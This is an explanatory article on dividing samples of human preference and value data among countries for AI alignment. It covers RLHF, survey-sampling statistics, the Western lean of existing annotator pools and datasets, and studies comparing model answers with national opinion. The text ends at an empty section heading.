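# How to divide samples of human values and preferences among countries and populations for AI alignment

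## Background: the data, and the decision about whom to ask

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to write by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. This stage, called pre-training, gives the model fluency and a lot of knowledge, but no standard of conduct. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that a pre-trained model tends to reproduce whatever its training text contains, including harmful and biased speech. Developers therefore train the model further, in work they call alignment, to bring its answers closer to what people want. Alignment relies heavily on human judgments. People read a model's answers and record which they prefer, and researchers also use questionnaires about what people in different countries consider important or right.

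A developer with money for a few thousand participants has to decide how many to recruit in each country, such as India, France or Fiji. That decision affects what the finished model treats as a good answer. Survey statisticians have worked on the same problem for decades, and most of the subject's vocabulary comes from them.

### How a judgment reaches the model

The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In Coyne's account, its simplest form has four steps. First, people called annotators rank several of a language model's outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, if several annotators ranked the same outputs, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. Third, the developer uses the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any output. Fourth, the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring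 outputs more likely.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a simple example of the data, taken from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on the answers of many models. Someone asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

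The reward model turns many such choices into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Let r(x, y) be the score of answer y to question x. The probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ is then σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Two answers with equal scores split the annotators evenly. A gap of 1 means that 73% prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The developer then adjusts the language model to earn a higher average score, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. The penalty is there because hard optimisation against an imperfect score tends to exploit errors in the score.

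Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a popular shortcut that drops the separate reward model. It keeps the same formula but uses the comparisons to adjust the language model directly, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a shift in the field towards such direct methods, and another towards feedback from AI systems alongside human annotators. Developers still have to decide whom to ask with either approach, because DPO learns from the same comparisons, and an AI judge gets its standards from people's earlier judgments or from rules that somebody wrote.

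The formula gives each answer one score, so it treats all annotators as if they had the same tastes. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring differences in taste can bias the scores and leave the model poorly matched to the people it is meant for. Suppose 80% of people in one country prefer a blunt answer to a tactful one, and 20% do in another. If nine in ten comparisons come from the first country, the pooled data show 74% for the blunt answer, and the reward model will score it about 1.05 higher. If half the comparisons come from each country, the pooled share is 50% and the gap is zero, even though opinions in both countries are the same as before.

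### Preference data, value surveys and norm datasets

Preference data are records of which of several model answers a person likes better. The choice between two answers about the South African president is one example. The annotator judges the text and doesn't have to explain the choice, so any values behind it stay implicit.

A value survey is a questionnaire that asks people directly what they consider important or right. The best-known example is the World Values Survey, which covers adults in many countries. A typical question, invented here for illustration, would be "How important is it that children learn obedience at home?", with answers from "very" to "not at all". A developer can ask a model the same question and compare its answers with those of a country's respondents.

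A norm dataset collects judgments on which behaviour is appropriate in a given society and situation. An invented example is, "A guest at a family dinner leaves food on the plate. In your country, is this polite, acceptable or rude?" The respondent reports a shared rule, which they may personally dislike. Some datasets fall between the types. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked ten annotators per scenario to pick the preferable of two actions or stay neutral, and counted a neutral answer as half a vote for each action. This is close to a norm dataset, but the annotators gave their own view of the better action, which may differ from what their society expects.

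Researchers can also convert value-survey data into preference data. *PLURAL* (2026) generates synthetic preference data from survey respondents in 92 countries, using several language-model calls per respondent. Because this is expensive, it uses a smaller sample from each country, matched to the national mix of sex, age and education, and puts the smallest acceptable sample at between 50 and 100 people per country. The resulting training data reflects the survey's choice of people, but it also involves more guesswork, since the respondents never compared any model answers themselves.

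### Pluralistic alignment

Ordinary alignment tends to reduce differing judgments to one preferred answer. Pluralistic alignment tries to make AI systems serve or reflect people whose values differ. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) distinguish three aims that researchers often conflate, and illustrate them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. A model with "Overton" pluralism presents the range of positions people hold: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep things as they are. A model with "steerable" pluralism follows a stated perspective, such as priority for people with limited mobility. A model with "distributional" pluralism gives answers in the same proportions as some population, for example 50%, 30% and 20%.

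Wu and Bodhwani insist that a pluralistic claim must also state whose preferences define success. The reference can be a whole population, a country or region, or a smaller group, and a poor choice can hide large errors. In their hypothetical case, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose yes. A model predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. The actual and predicted averages across both groups are 50%, so a test against the average finds no error, although the model is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points.

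A developer who decides to represent "the people of a country" must still choose between all its adults and a narrower group, such as those who use generative AI. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, for which participants were recruited in five countries with the aim of matching each country's generative AI users by age, gender, education and ethnicity. That target is defensible, but it differs from the adult population where those users are younger or better educated than other residents. Outsiders cannot always tell what a developer chose. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of companies' published documents, found that Google's 2023 report on its Gemini models mentions attention to gender presentation, age, race and ethnicity in "certain" data collection, without making clear whether this covered the preference data.

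### Strata, allocation and weights

A stratum is a group that survey statisticians sample separately. *Survey Sampling and Estimation*, a course by two Statistics Canada methodologists (Malo and Jocelyn, 2019), describes the procedure. The statistician divides the population into strata that do not overlap, divides the total sample among them, selects people independently within each, and estimates results for each. Countries are convenient strata because almost everybody has one country of residence, but a study could also use languages, religions or regions within a country. Statistics Canada's guidelines recommend choosing strata to suit the survey's objective and grouping people who are similar on the matter being studied. Some countries meet the second condition better than others, since people within a large country may differ more from one another than the country differs from its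 neighbours.

Allocation means dividing a fixed number of participants among the strata, which the developer does before collecting any data. After collection, an analyst can give each response a weight, a number that sets how much the response counts in a result. To make countries count in proportion to their populations, the analyst divides each country's share of the population by its share of the sample. If a country has 9% of the people and 18% of the participants, each of its responses gets a weight of 0.5.

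The two steps are easy to distinguish in the European Social Survey, Europe's largest comparative study of attitudes. According to its user guide (European Social Survey, 2023), national samples are designed to reach a minimum effective size, which gives most countries similar precision. Countries therefore have similar sample sizes despite their different populations. Analysts who combine countries apply the survey's population weight, which is the same for everyone within a country, so Germany counts for far more than Estonia.

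The allocation of a sample determines how precisely each group's views are known, and weighting the answers afterwards changes only how much each group counts. A developer who has asked ten people in a country can weight their answers to count as much as a thousand, but they are still ten people's opinions, and anything unusual about those ten is magnified a hundredfold. Weighting answers down doesn't cause this problem. A thousand answers from a small country can give a precise estimate of its views and still count for little in a world average.

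The same choice arises in model training. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) offers two schemes. One trains only on a panel of raters drawn by lottery to match population quotas. The other keeps every rater and weights each by their chance of being drawn for such a panel. If a developer uses neither, the allocation of the sample also determines how much each country counts in training. Standard training counts every comparison once, so a country that supplies 30% of the comparisons also supplies 30% of the terms in the training loss.

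### Margin of error

Pollsters express precision as a margin of error. Suppose a poll finds 58% support with a margin of 3 percentage points. Then the true figure for the whole population probably lies between 55% and 61%, where "probably" by convention means 95 times in 100. For a simple random sample of n people in which a proportion p gives a certain answer, the margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), a rearrangement of the sample-size formula in USAID's *Feed the Future Population-Based Survey Sampling Guide* (2018). It is widest when opinion splits evenly. At p = 0.5 it becomes

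margin of error ≈ 0.98 / √n.

With 100 people this gives 0.98/10, or 9.8 points. With 400 people it gives 4.9 points, so halving the margin takes four times as many participants. A sample that is large enough overall can be too small for the groups within it. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American pollsters' association, gives the example of a survey of 1,000 adults, where the margin is about 3 points overall but 6.9 points for the 200 Hispanic respondents. By the same formula, the margin for ten annotators on a single scenario is roughly 31 points, which is too wide to tell which of two actions a population favours unless the population is nearly unanimous.

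A country's population barely affects how precisely a sample of a given size describes it. The University of Michigan's *Appendix C (Additional Information on Different Sampling Techniques and Terminologies)* gives the correction for population size, which multiplies the sampling variance by 1 − n/N, where n is the sample size and N is the population. For 500 people from a country of one million, the factor is 0.9995, so they describe their country about as precisely as 500 people describe a country of 900 million, provided opinion is as divided in one as in the other. Much of the disagreement over allocation rules stems from this fact.

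Recruitment is a larger concern. AAPOR restricts the margin of error to samples in which everyone has a known, nonzero chance of selection, and excludes opt-in online surveys. Sana and colleagues describe the rater pools used for preference training as typically convenience samples, which don't meet that condition. Hubbard, Lin and colleagues (2016) add in *Sample Design* that such samples are likely to be biased and that the bias is impossible to measure. For most preference data, then, 0.98/√n gives the error that would remain if recruitment had been ideal. It is still useful for comparing allocations, but nobody should print it next to a result as if it covered every possible source of error.

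### Effective sample size

Weights can restore a country's proper share in a combined result, but unequal weights usually cost precision. The effective sample size measures the cost as the number of equally weighted responses that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

If 50 of 100 responses have a weight of 1 and the other 50 have a weight of 3, the weights sum to 200, and the square of that is 40,000. The squared weights sum to 50 × 1 + 50 × 9 = 500. The effective size is 40,000/500 = 80, compared with 100 if the weights were equal, and the margin of error rises from 9.8 points to 11.0.

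Zipf and Valliant (2025), in *Design Effects and Effective Sample Size*, give the formula in an equivalent form, n/(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. They trace it to the statistician Leslie Kish and caution that it rests on restrictive assumptions, including that answers vary equally within every stratum. In one of their examples, a sample of mental health organisations chosen by number of beds, Kish's formula made the design look six times worse than simple random sampling, but a method that accounted for the link between beds and spending showed it was better than simple random sampling. The formula concerns only the combined figure. Within a country whose respondents all carry the same weight, the effective size is the number of respondents.

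Preference data also have a clustering problem, because one annotator often judges many pairs of answers, and one person's judgments resemble each other. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people on one street. They correct for it by dividing the sample size by 1 + (b − 1) × roh, where b is the number of observations per cluster and roh measures how alike those observations are. If each annotator is a cluster, and 100 annotators make 20 comparisons each with a roh of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9 and the 2,000 comparisons are equivalent to about 690 independent ones. The number of comparisons in a dataset therefore overstates how well the dataset captures a country, and it is safer to allocate numbers of people.

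### Four countries and 2,000 participants

The allocation rules are easier to compare in a small invented world with four countries and one billion people. A developer has 2,000 participants to divide among the countries.

| Country | Population | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|
| A | 900 million | 90% |
| B | 90 million | 9% |
| C | 9 million | 0.9% |
| D | 1 million | 0.1% |

We first assume that the developer can draw people at random in every country and that a participant costs the same everywhere. The populations of real countries are just as uneven in size, from India and China to island states.

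Equal allocation takes the same number of participants from every country. Proportional allocation takes participants from each country in proportion to its population. Need-based allocation takes more participants from the countries where extra data would help most. Need can be defined by disagreement among the people there, the model's errors about them, or the risk of harm to them.

Square-root allocation is a compromise between the equal and proportional rules. It divides the sample in proportion to the square root of each country's population, so a country with 100 times the population of another gets 10 times the participants.

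## How far existing data and models lean towards the West

Researchers in this field use "the West" loosely, mostly to mean North America, Western Europe, Australia and New Zealand. They use "Western lean" for two different things. Western people may supply more of the data than their numbers warrant, or a finished model's answers may resemble Western opinion more closely than opinion elsewhere. The history of preference data gives some reason to doubt that the first causes the second.

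### The early annotators

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, on comparisons from about 40 contractors found through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a voluntary survey that 19 of them answered. By nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, while Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe had 5% each. These percentages fit 18 answers, which would mean four North Americans (three Americans and one Canadian) and no Western Europeans.

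Most of the InstructGPT labellers who answered the survey were not Western. *Decoding Alignment* places 53% of them in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, but the first figure is the share who gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, and the second is the share with American nationality. OpenAI's previous project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), had a more American workforce. Its labellers compared summaries of texts, and of the 21 who took part in a similar survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino.

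OpenAI chose InstructGPT's contractors partly for their agreement with its own researchers, so the presence of Filipinos and Bangladeshis among them does not show that the model learned Filipino or Bangladeshi values. Candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked model answers, and the company applied a soft cut-off of 75% agreement on each task. A candidate from Dhaka whose sense of what is offensive differed from the researchers' would have scored lower, but a sample meant to represent Bangladesh would need people like that. The successful candidates then followed the researchers' written instructions and asked about difficult cases in a shared chat room. For borderline cases in the final evaluations, they were told to pick the answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. OpenAI estimated that about 96% of the data was in English, and thought the true figure might be 99% or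 more.

OpenAI acknowledged this in its paper, which says the model was aligned to the preferences of the labellers and of the researchers who instructed them. It adds that the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, who had joined through a waiting list that started with the company's own employees. It also says the labellers were clearly unrepresentative of the people who would use the model. Workers from poorer countries were paid to apply an American company's standard rather than to say what they wanted.

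The instructions left some room for personal judgement, since the labellers agreed only about 73% of the time. Most comparisons went to a single contractor, so where contractors would have disagreed, the reward model was trained on the preference of whoever got the task. But these were individual preferences. Even if OpenAI had drawn the four Filipinos at random, the margin of error would be 49 percentage points, so their choices are almost no evidence of opinion in the Philippines.

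Many researchers have used Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, a public set of comparisons, for training. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the company relied on about 30 main workers. It hired roughly half through Upwork and chose the rest from US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The Mechanical Turk workers took on more tasks and usually supplied 80–85% of the main group's comparisons in a given week, so about 15 people living in the United States produced most of that group's comparisons.

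Those 15 people also had more say than OpenAI's contractors. Anthropic gave them instructions and talked to them daily, but it largely relied on their common sense to decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Its demographic survey covered ethnicity, age, education and other traits, but not nationality. Of the 28 main workers who answered, 68% were white and 71% had at least a college degree. For a related project, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic recruited 324 US-based workers to provoke models into harmful answers. Of these, 66% had at least a college degree, compared with 33% in the US census.

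Information about the workforce behind commercial models becomes scarce after 2022. *Decoding Alignment* found no further details of labellers for GPT-4 or OpenAI's follow-up work. Public datasets are easier for outsiders to examine, and three of the recent ones were designed to be more representative.

### Three datasets built for breadth

PRISM is the best known of these datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person filled in a survey about their background and values, then held several conversations with language models and scored the models' answers. The participants were born in 75 countries, a number often quoted as a measure of PRISM's reach. It counts countries of birth rather than residence, so someone born in Nigeria who now lives in the UK is counted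 under Nigeria.

The researchers recruited samples in the United Kingdom and the United States that matched the census by age, ethnicity and gender. Prolific offered such samples only for these two countries and required at least 300 people for each. For the rest of the world, the researchers ran 33 separate national studies and set quotas to give each world region a similar number of people. Without the quotas, Prolific's large pool of workers in Europe and North America would have dominated the sample.

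The two minimum quotas reserve 600 places, or 40% of the sample, for two countries with about 5% of the world's population. That leaves at most 900 people for the 33 national studies, an average of about 27 each. A random sample of 27 would have a margin of error of 19 points, so PRISM can show differences between regions but gives little information about most individual countries. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample still leans white, Western and educated. All participants also speak English.

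OpenAI's collective alignment project asked the public about its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) presents a dataset from the project, with judgments from about 1,000 people in 19 countries. OpenAI had earlier reported that about a third of the participants lived in the United States and that all had to be able to read English. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of up to 20 prompts. They also rated criteria for a good answer from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this"), and could add their own.

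One of the prompts asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to avoid religious commentary, and others wanted it to explain the Islamic context. The project's condensed list keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt, chosen by average rating. For this prompt, it includes a neutral tone, cited economic advantages, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies, but not the Islamic context. Each criterion had about 17 raters on average, so if Americans were spread evenly over the prompts, five or six of the raters for each criterion on this prompt would have been American. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the condensed list often reflects the dominant views among participants.

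A follow-up included 297 new people from 31 countries. Participants preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, and the figure was similar for returning and new participants. The criteria therefore carry over to some extent to a wider group. But 60% is not far above the 50% expected by chance, and an average over 31 countries can hide a poor fit in several of them.

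Meta's Community Alignment dataset is much larger, with 233,319 comparisons, but covers fewer countries. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, its annotators came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and the dataset is multilingual, unlike PRISM and the OpenAI project. The five countries have about 26% of the world's people, and India alone accounts for more than two-thirds of that. None of the five is in Africa, the Middle East, Southeast Asia or East Asia, so the dataset leaves out China, which has about 17% of the world's population.

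The table compares shares of the data with rounded shares of world population. A ratio of 1 means a country supplied data in proportion to its population.

| Dataset | Country | Share of data | Share of world | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (labellers who gave a nationality) | Philippines | 22% | 1.4% | 16 |
| | Bangladesh | 22% | 2.1% | 10 |
| | United States | 17% | 4.2% | 4 |
| Helpful-and-harmless (main workers' comparisons) | United States | 80–85% or more | 4.2% | about 20 |
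| PRISM (participants, from minimum quotas) | United Kingdom | at least 20% | 0.8% | 24 or more |
| | United States | at least 20% | 4.2% | 5 or more |
| OpenAI collective alignment (participants) | United States | about 33% | 4.2% | 8 |
| Community Alignment (comparisons) | All five countries together | 100% | 26% | 4 |

The United States has more than its proportional share in every row where it appears alone, but the United Kingdom has the highest ratio, and the Philippines has a much higher ratio than the United States in the InstructGPT data. Small countries easily get high ratios. For example, if Community Alignment had split its comparisons equally among its five countries, Italy would have had about 27 times its proportional share and India 1.1 times. A high ratio is not in itself a fault, because a dataset meant for comparing countries has good reason to depart from population shares.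 Ratios of zero are a more serious problem, because weighting the data later cannot add people who were never included.

### What the benchmarks miss

Developers find out about cultural errors mainly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. If no benchmark covers a region's customs or values, a model can get them wrong without anyone noticing.

In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps by comparing 277 cultural benchmarks with FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public collections of web text for pre-training that together hold 30.9 billion documents. They could infer a document's region from its web address for about a quarter of the documents. They sorted the text and the benchmarks into 14 cultural categories, such as knowledge, artefacts, values and communicative goals. With 19 world regions, this gives 266 combinations of region and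 category. They counted a combination as present in web text if at least 50 documents supported it, and as tested if at least one benchmark touched on it.

Web text was present for all 266 combinations of 19 regions and 14 categories, but 56 combinations (21%) had no benchmark. Four regions account for 34 of these gaps: the Caribbean lacked benchmarks in 11 categories, Central America in 10, Central Asia in 7 and Middle Africa in 6. The social setting of communication and communicative goals were each untested in 10 regions, and the four categories that deal with values had 18 gaps in total. Benchmark builders have more often tested factual knowledge, concepts and objects, such as national dishes, for which it is easier to write questions with one right answer than it is for matters such as how to refuse an invitation.

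These results depend on rough labels. When two people assigned web topics to the categories, their agreement was only fair (a Cohen's kappa of 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The automatic labels matched the two people's agreed label in only 22% of cases. Al Ghussin and colleagues therefore reassigned the labels at random 1,000 times, at the observed error rate, and the coverage counts held every time. The thresholds are also lenient. Fifty documents is a tiny share of a collection of billions, and a single benchmark doesn't test a topic thoroughly, so the true gaps in testing are probably larger than 21%.

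A finer division shows many more gaps. When the researchers replaced world regions with pairs of a language and a country, 64% of the combinations had web text but no benchmark. Some of the pairs with no benchmark for their region at all involve a country's main language, such as Bosnian in Bosnia, for which the collection holds 3 million documents. The West has gaps too. British English has more documents than any other pair, but no benchmark covers it in 8 of the 14 categories.

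### How models' answers compare with people's

To measure a model's values, researchers need a scale on which they can score both people and models. Meta's researchers used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first.

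*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* compared 15,000 people with 21 models. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in the same five countries as Community Alignment. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday chatbot requests, such as a request for travel advice, and chose one of four answers to each. The researchers prepared a balanced answer and one for each end of a value dimension, and the fourth was a model's default reply. On the secular-traditional dimension, the secular answer scored 1, the balanced answer 0.5 and the traditional answer 0, and each person's score was the average across their choices. The 21 models wrote their own answers to the same requests, and another model, GPT-4o, judged which way these leaned.

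In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular and self-expression corner. The headline result is that the models match only 41% of human preference scores. The researchers calculated this by taking the lowest model score on each dimension and finding the share of people who scored at or above both. If the lowest scores had been 0.6 and 0.6, for example, a person with 0.7 and 0.8 would have counted as matched, but a person with 0.7 and 0.5 would not. The 41% doesn't measure how often people liked the models' answers, which may be higher or lower.

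People's scores centred on "balanced" in all five countries, and each country had a substantial number of people in every corner of the value map. Many Americans therefore also fall outside the models' range. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and in Hindi some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers. Part of the spread among people must be noise, because a person's score on one dimension rests on about seven choices. GPT-4o also made errors, judging 80–91% of the prepared answers correctly. Neither the noise nor these errors would explain why 21 models from different companies ended up in the same corner.

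Five countries are too few to show where in the world the models fit best. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) compared eight models with people in 66 countries on 144 World Values Survey questions. They asked each model what percentage of people would choose each option, then measured how far its percentages would have to shift to match a country's. On a question with four options, moving 30% of the answers by one option gives a distance of 0.3. Dividing that by 3, the largest possible distance, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of 0.9.

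DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company, scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. For China, it scored 0.817 when questioned in English and 0.850 in Chinese. GPT-5, from the American company OpenAI, was closer to Chinese opinion in both languages, scoring 0.835 in English and 0.860 in Chinese.

A high score can also mean that a country's opinions lie near the world average, since such a country is close to almost any distribution. Liu, Kaneko and Chu therefore measured how well the average human answer would fit each country. Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia were all closer to that average than to DeepSeek-R1. The model fitted most countries worse than the average did, but it fitted the United States about as well and several other rich countries better, which is stronger evidence of a Western lean than the raw ranking.

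Survey questions show which opinions a model reports, but people more often ask for advice. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten personal dilemmas, including an arranged marriage, a job abroad for the eldest child of ageing parents, and a husband who wants his wife to give up her career. For nine countries, each dilemma came in three versions: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. A version for the United States, in English without such a sentence, brought the total to 840 answers. Two other language models rated each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and Jeripity Venkata compared the ratings with national averages on World Values Survey items, rescaled to the same range.

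On average the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey figure. The gap was 1.85 for Nigeria, the largest of the ten, and 0.82 for India. The study's detailed scores imply larger gaps for Russia and China (about 1.2 each) and Brazil (0.9) than for India, although the abstract names India as the other extreme case. Advice for India was the least individualist of all, averaging about 3.0. Japan was the exception, with advice 0.43 points more collectivist than the survey figure. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the models learned an outdated stereotype of a group-minded Japan.

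The average result points in the same direction as Meta's, but there are reasons to distrust the sizes of the gaps. Japan's survey figure is 5.00, the top of the scale, for four of the ten dilemmas, so on those the advice could only match it or be more collectivist. Nigeria's is 1.00 or 1.09 for four dilemmas, which nearly guarantees that the advice will be more individualist. The study explains such values as national averages at the theoretical end of a scale, but that would require every respondent in the country to give the same extreme answer. It seems more likely that the rescaling stretched the differences between countries.

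Some of the survey items also seem not to match the attitudes they are meant to measure. The study uses items Q45 and Q71 from the World Values Survey's seventh-wave questionnaire to measure attitudes to divorce and to questioning authority, but Q45 is about greater respect for authority and Q71 is about confidence in the government. The gap is also 0.68 for Germany and about 0.65 for the United States, compared with about 0.2 for Mexico, so "Western" is an odd name for it. The study still shows that advice for Nigerian and Japanese users scored almost the same, about 3.9 and 3.7, although the two societies differ enormously in surveys.

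The most careful recent measurement gave a similar result. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, used a dataset in which more than 25,000 people, mostly students, in 90 societies rated the appropriateness of 150 scenarios from −2.5 to 2.5. Each scenario places an everyday behaviour, such as laughing or reading a newspaper, in a particular situation. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating in each society. They used GPT-5 to form their hypotheses and registered these publicly before testing the other three models.

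The models underestimated the differences between societies. Averaged over scenarios, the standard deviation of their estimates across societies was 43% to 49% of that of the real averages, depending on the model. The estimates were also a poor guide to which societies were stricter. Their correlation with the real averages across societies was only 0.23 to 0.33 for a typical scenario, though it was higher for kissing and flirting, and low for ordinary behaviours such as talking. Asking in the local language helped a little. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia gave different ratings on the same Arabic questionnaire, but none of the four models reproduced the difference in either English or Arabic.

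Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. For three of the four models, these default ratings were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom were also close. But when the researchers compared the default ratings with people's actual answers, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies, so the defaults resemble the models' estimates for Americans more than Americans' own answers. The models' errors were smaller for richer and more developed societies, but most of this pattern disappeared once the researchers allowed for how unusual a society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied.

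### Text, candidate answers and annotators

A developer who wants to correct the Western lean by recruiting annotators in other countries needs to know how much of it came from annotators. Other possible sources include the pre-training text and the candidate answers that annotators had to choose between.

Pre-training text is a plausible source of the Western lean. In Al Ghussin and colleagues' audit, the amount of web text differs more than a hundredfold between regions, and DeepSeek-R1's distance from Chinese opinion is easier to understand if Chinese and American companies train on much the same English-heavy web. Liu, Kaneko and Chu favour this explanation, but they point out that the quantity of text doesn't explain the good fit for Slovakia and Mongolia. Eriksson and colleagues tentatively suggest that models know more about norms for kissing and flirting because people write about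 them more explicitly. However, the researchers tested all these models after alignment. Isolating the effect of the text would require putting the same questions to a model before and after its preference training.

Experiments by Meta's researchers show directly that the candidate answers annotators choose from often leave out traditional and survival values. Suppose a person writes to a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. A religious annotator may want an answer that mentions faith, but if all four candidates are secular, the annotator has to pick a secular one, and the data will record a preference for it. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the ordinary way, on average only 15% of the sets contained an answer with traditional values, and 30% contained one with survival values. In the 85% of sets without a traditional answer, an annotator with traditional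 values could not express that preference, whatever country they lived in.

The researchers then used PRISM's prompts and original answers to try to steer models towards each end of the two dimensions. Four alignment methods, including DPO, largely failed. All four did substantially better when the researchers replaced the answers with sets designed to differ in values. PRISM has some of the most varied participants of any public preference dataset, but that did not make up for its uniform answers. OpenAI's collective alignment project avoided the problem by having a model first describe several viewpoints and then write an answer for each.

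The evidence that annotators cause models' Western lean is weaker than many accounts assume. Jeripity Venkata lists them among the likely causes, arguing that raters come mainly from individualist, English-speaking societies, but offers no data on who they were. The description fits Anthropic's early workers but not OpenAI's. If annotators' nationality mattered much, one might expect the two companies' models to differ, yet their average gaps in the same study were close, at 0.89 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.92 for GPT-5.4. This doesn't rule out an effect from annotators, because the workforces of 2022 may have little in common with those behind models released years later. The people who write the instructions may also matter more than the annotators, and in both companies' early projects the instructions came from the companies' own researchers.

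To determine how much of the lean comes from annotators, researchers could start with one pre-trained model, one set of prompts and one varied set of candidate answers. They would ask a sample of people in each of two countries to compare the answers under the same instructions, train a copy of the model on each country's choices, and test both copies. The four comparisons between models and people instead measured finished commercial or open models whose annotators were unknown or mixed. Their figures therefore cannot be used to separate the effect of annotators from other causes, or to estimate how far a different allocation of participants would reduce the lean.

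## What the sample is for

How a developer should divide a sample depends on what the sample is for, even if researchers know exactly how much annotators contribute to the Western lean. In the four-country example, dividing the 2,000 participants in proportion to population puts 1,800 in A and 2 in D, and gives the world average a margin of error of 2.2 points. Taking 500 people from each country and weighting their answers by population raises that margin to 4.0 points. But the equal split is better for measuring opinion within D, where 500 people give a margin of 4.4 points and 2 people give almost no information about the country. For some purposes, the developer needs neither the world average nor opinion within D.

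### Three roles for an annotator

Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators, which developers rarely state and often mix. In the first, extension, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. The developer should recruit people who reliably answer as its own staff would, and it can overrule them when they don't. Coyne places InstructGPT here because OpenAI screened contractors for agreement with its researchers. National shares don't matter for this purpose, so the large share of Filipinos among the InstructGPT labellers was neither a bias nor a gain in representation.

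Annotators who provide evidence tell designers something the designers don't already know, so a designer who disagrees with them has a reason to reconsider. The evidence can concern a fact, such as the correct dose of a medicine, or what a community believes. For facts, the developer should recruit people with relevant knowledge. Harm is a harder case, because the people exposed to a harm can often see it coming when outsiders can't. Coyne therefore argues that evidence about harm should come from a diverse pool of annotators, which need not match population shares. Ten people from D who recognise a local insult or fraud may add more than another thousand from A.

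Coyne also counts Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data as evidence. The company chose workers for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, not for agreement with its staff, and hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". On this reading, relying so heavily on a few US residents is a problem because they might overlook some harms. The mismatch between where the workers live and how the world's population is distributed matters only if the company wanted to know what people around the world think.

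In the third role, annotators have authority. Designers have a reason to follow their choices because of whom the annotators represent, even if nobody can show that the choices are correct. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature, and requires the developer to select the annotators randomly or representatively from the population and to agree to be bound by their decisions. The developer then cannot remove people for disagreeing with its staff, as it could under extension. A company that advertises public input but keeps control of the result shifts some of the blame for bad outputs onto people who had no power to prevent them.

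Coyne recommends relying on different people for different questions. Designers can settle a chatbot's tone, since it is their product, and people with the relevant knowledge can check its facts. Whether a phrase is offensive depends on what a community thinks. A representative group should decide whether a model should take a position on a political controversy. A developer may therefore need several samples with different allocations. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how much weight to give each sample when their results conflict.

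### Describing countries, describing humanity and serving users

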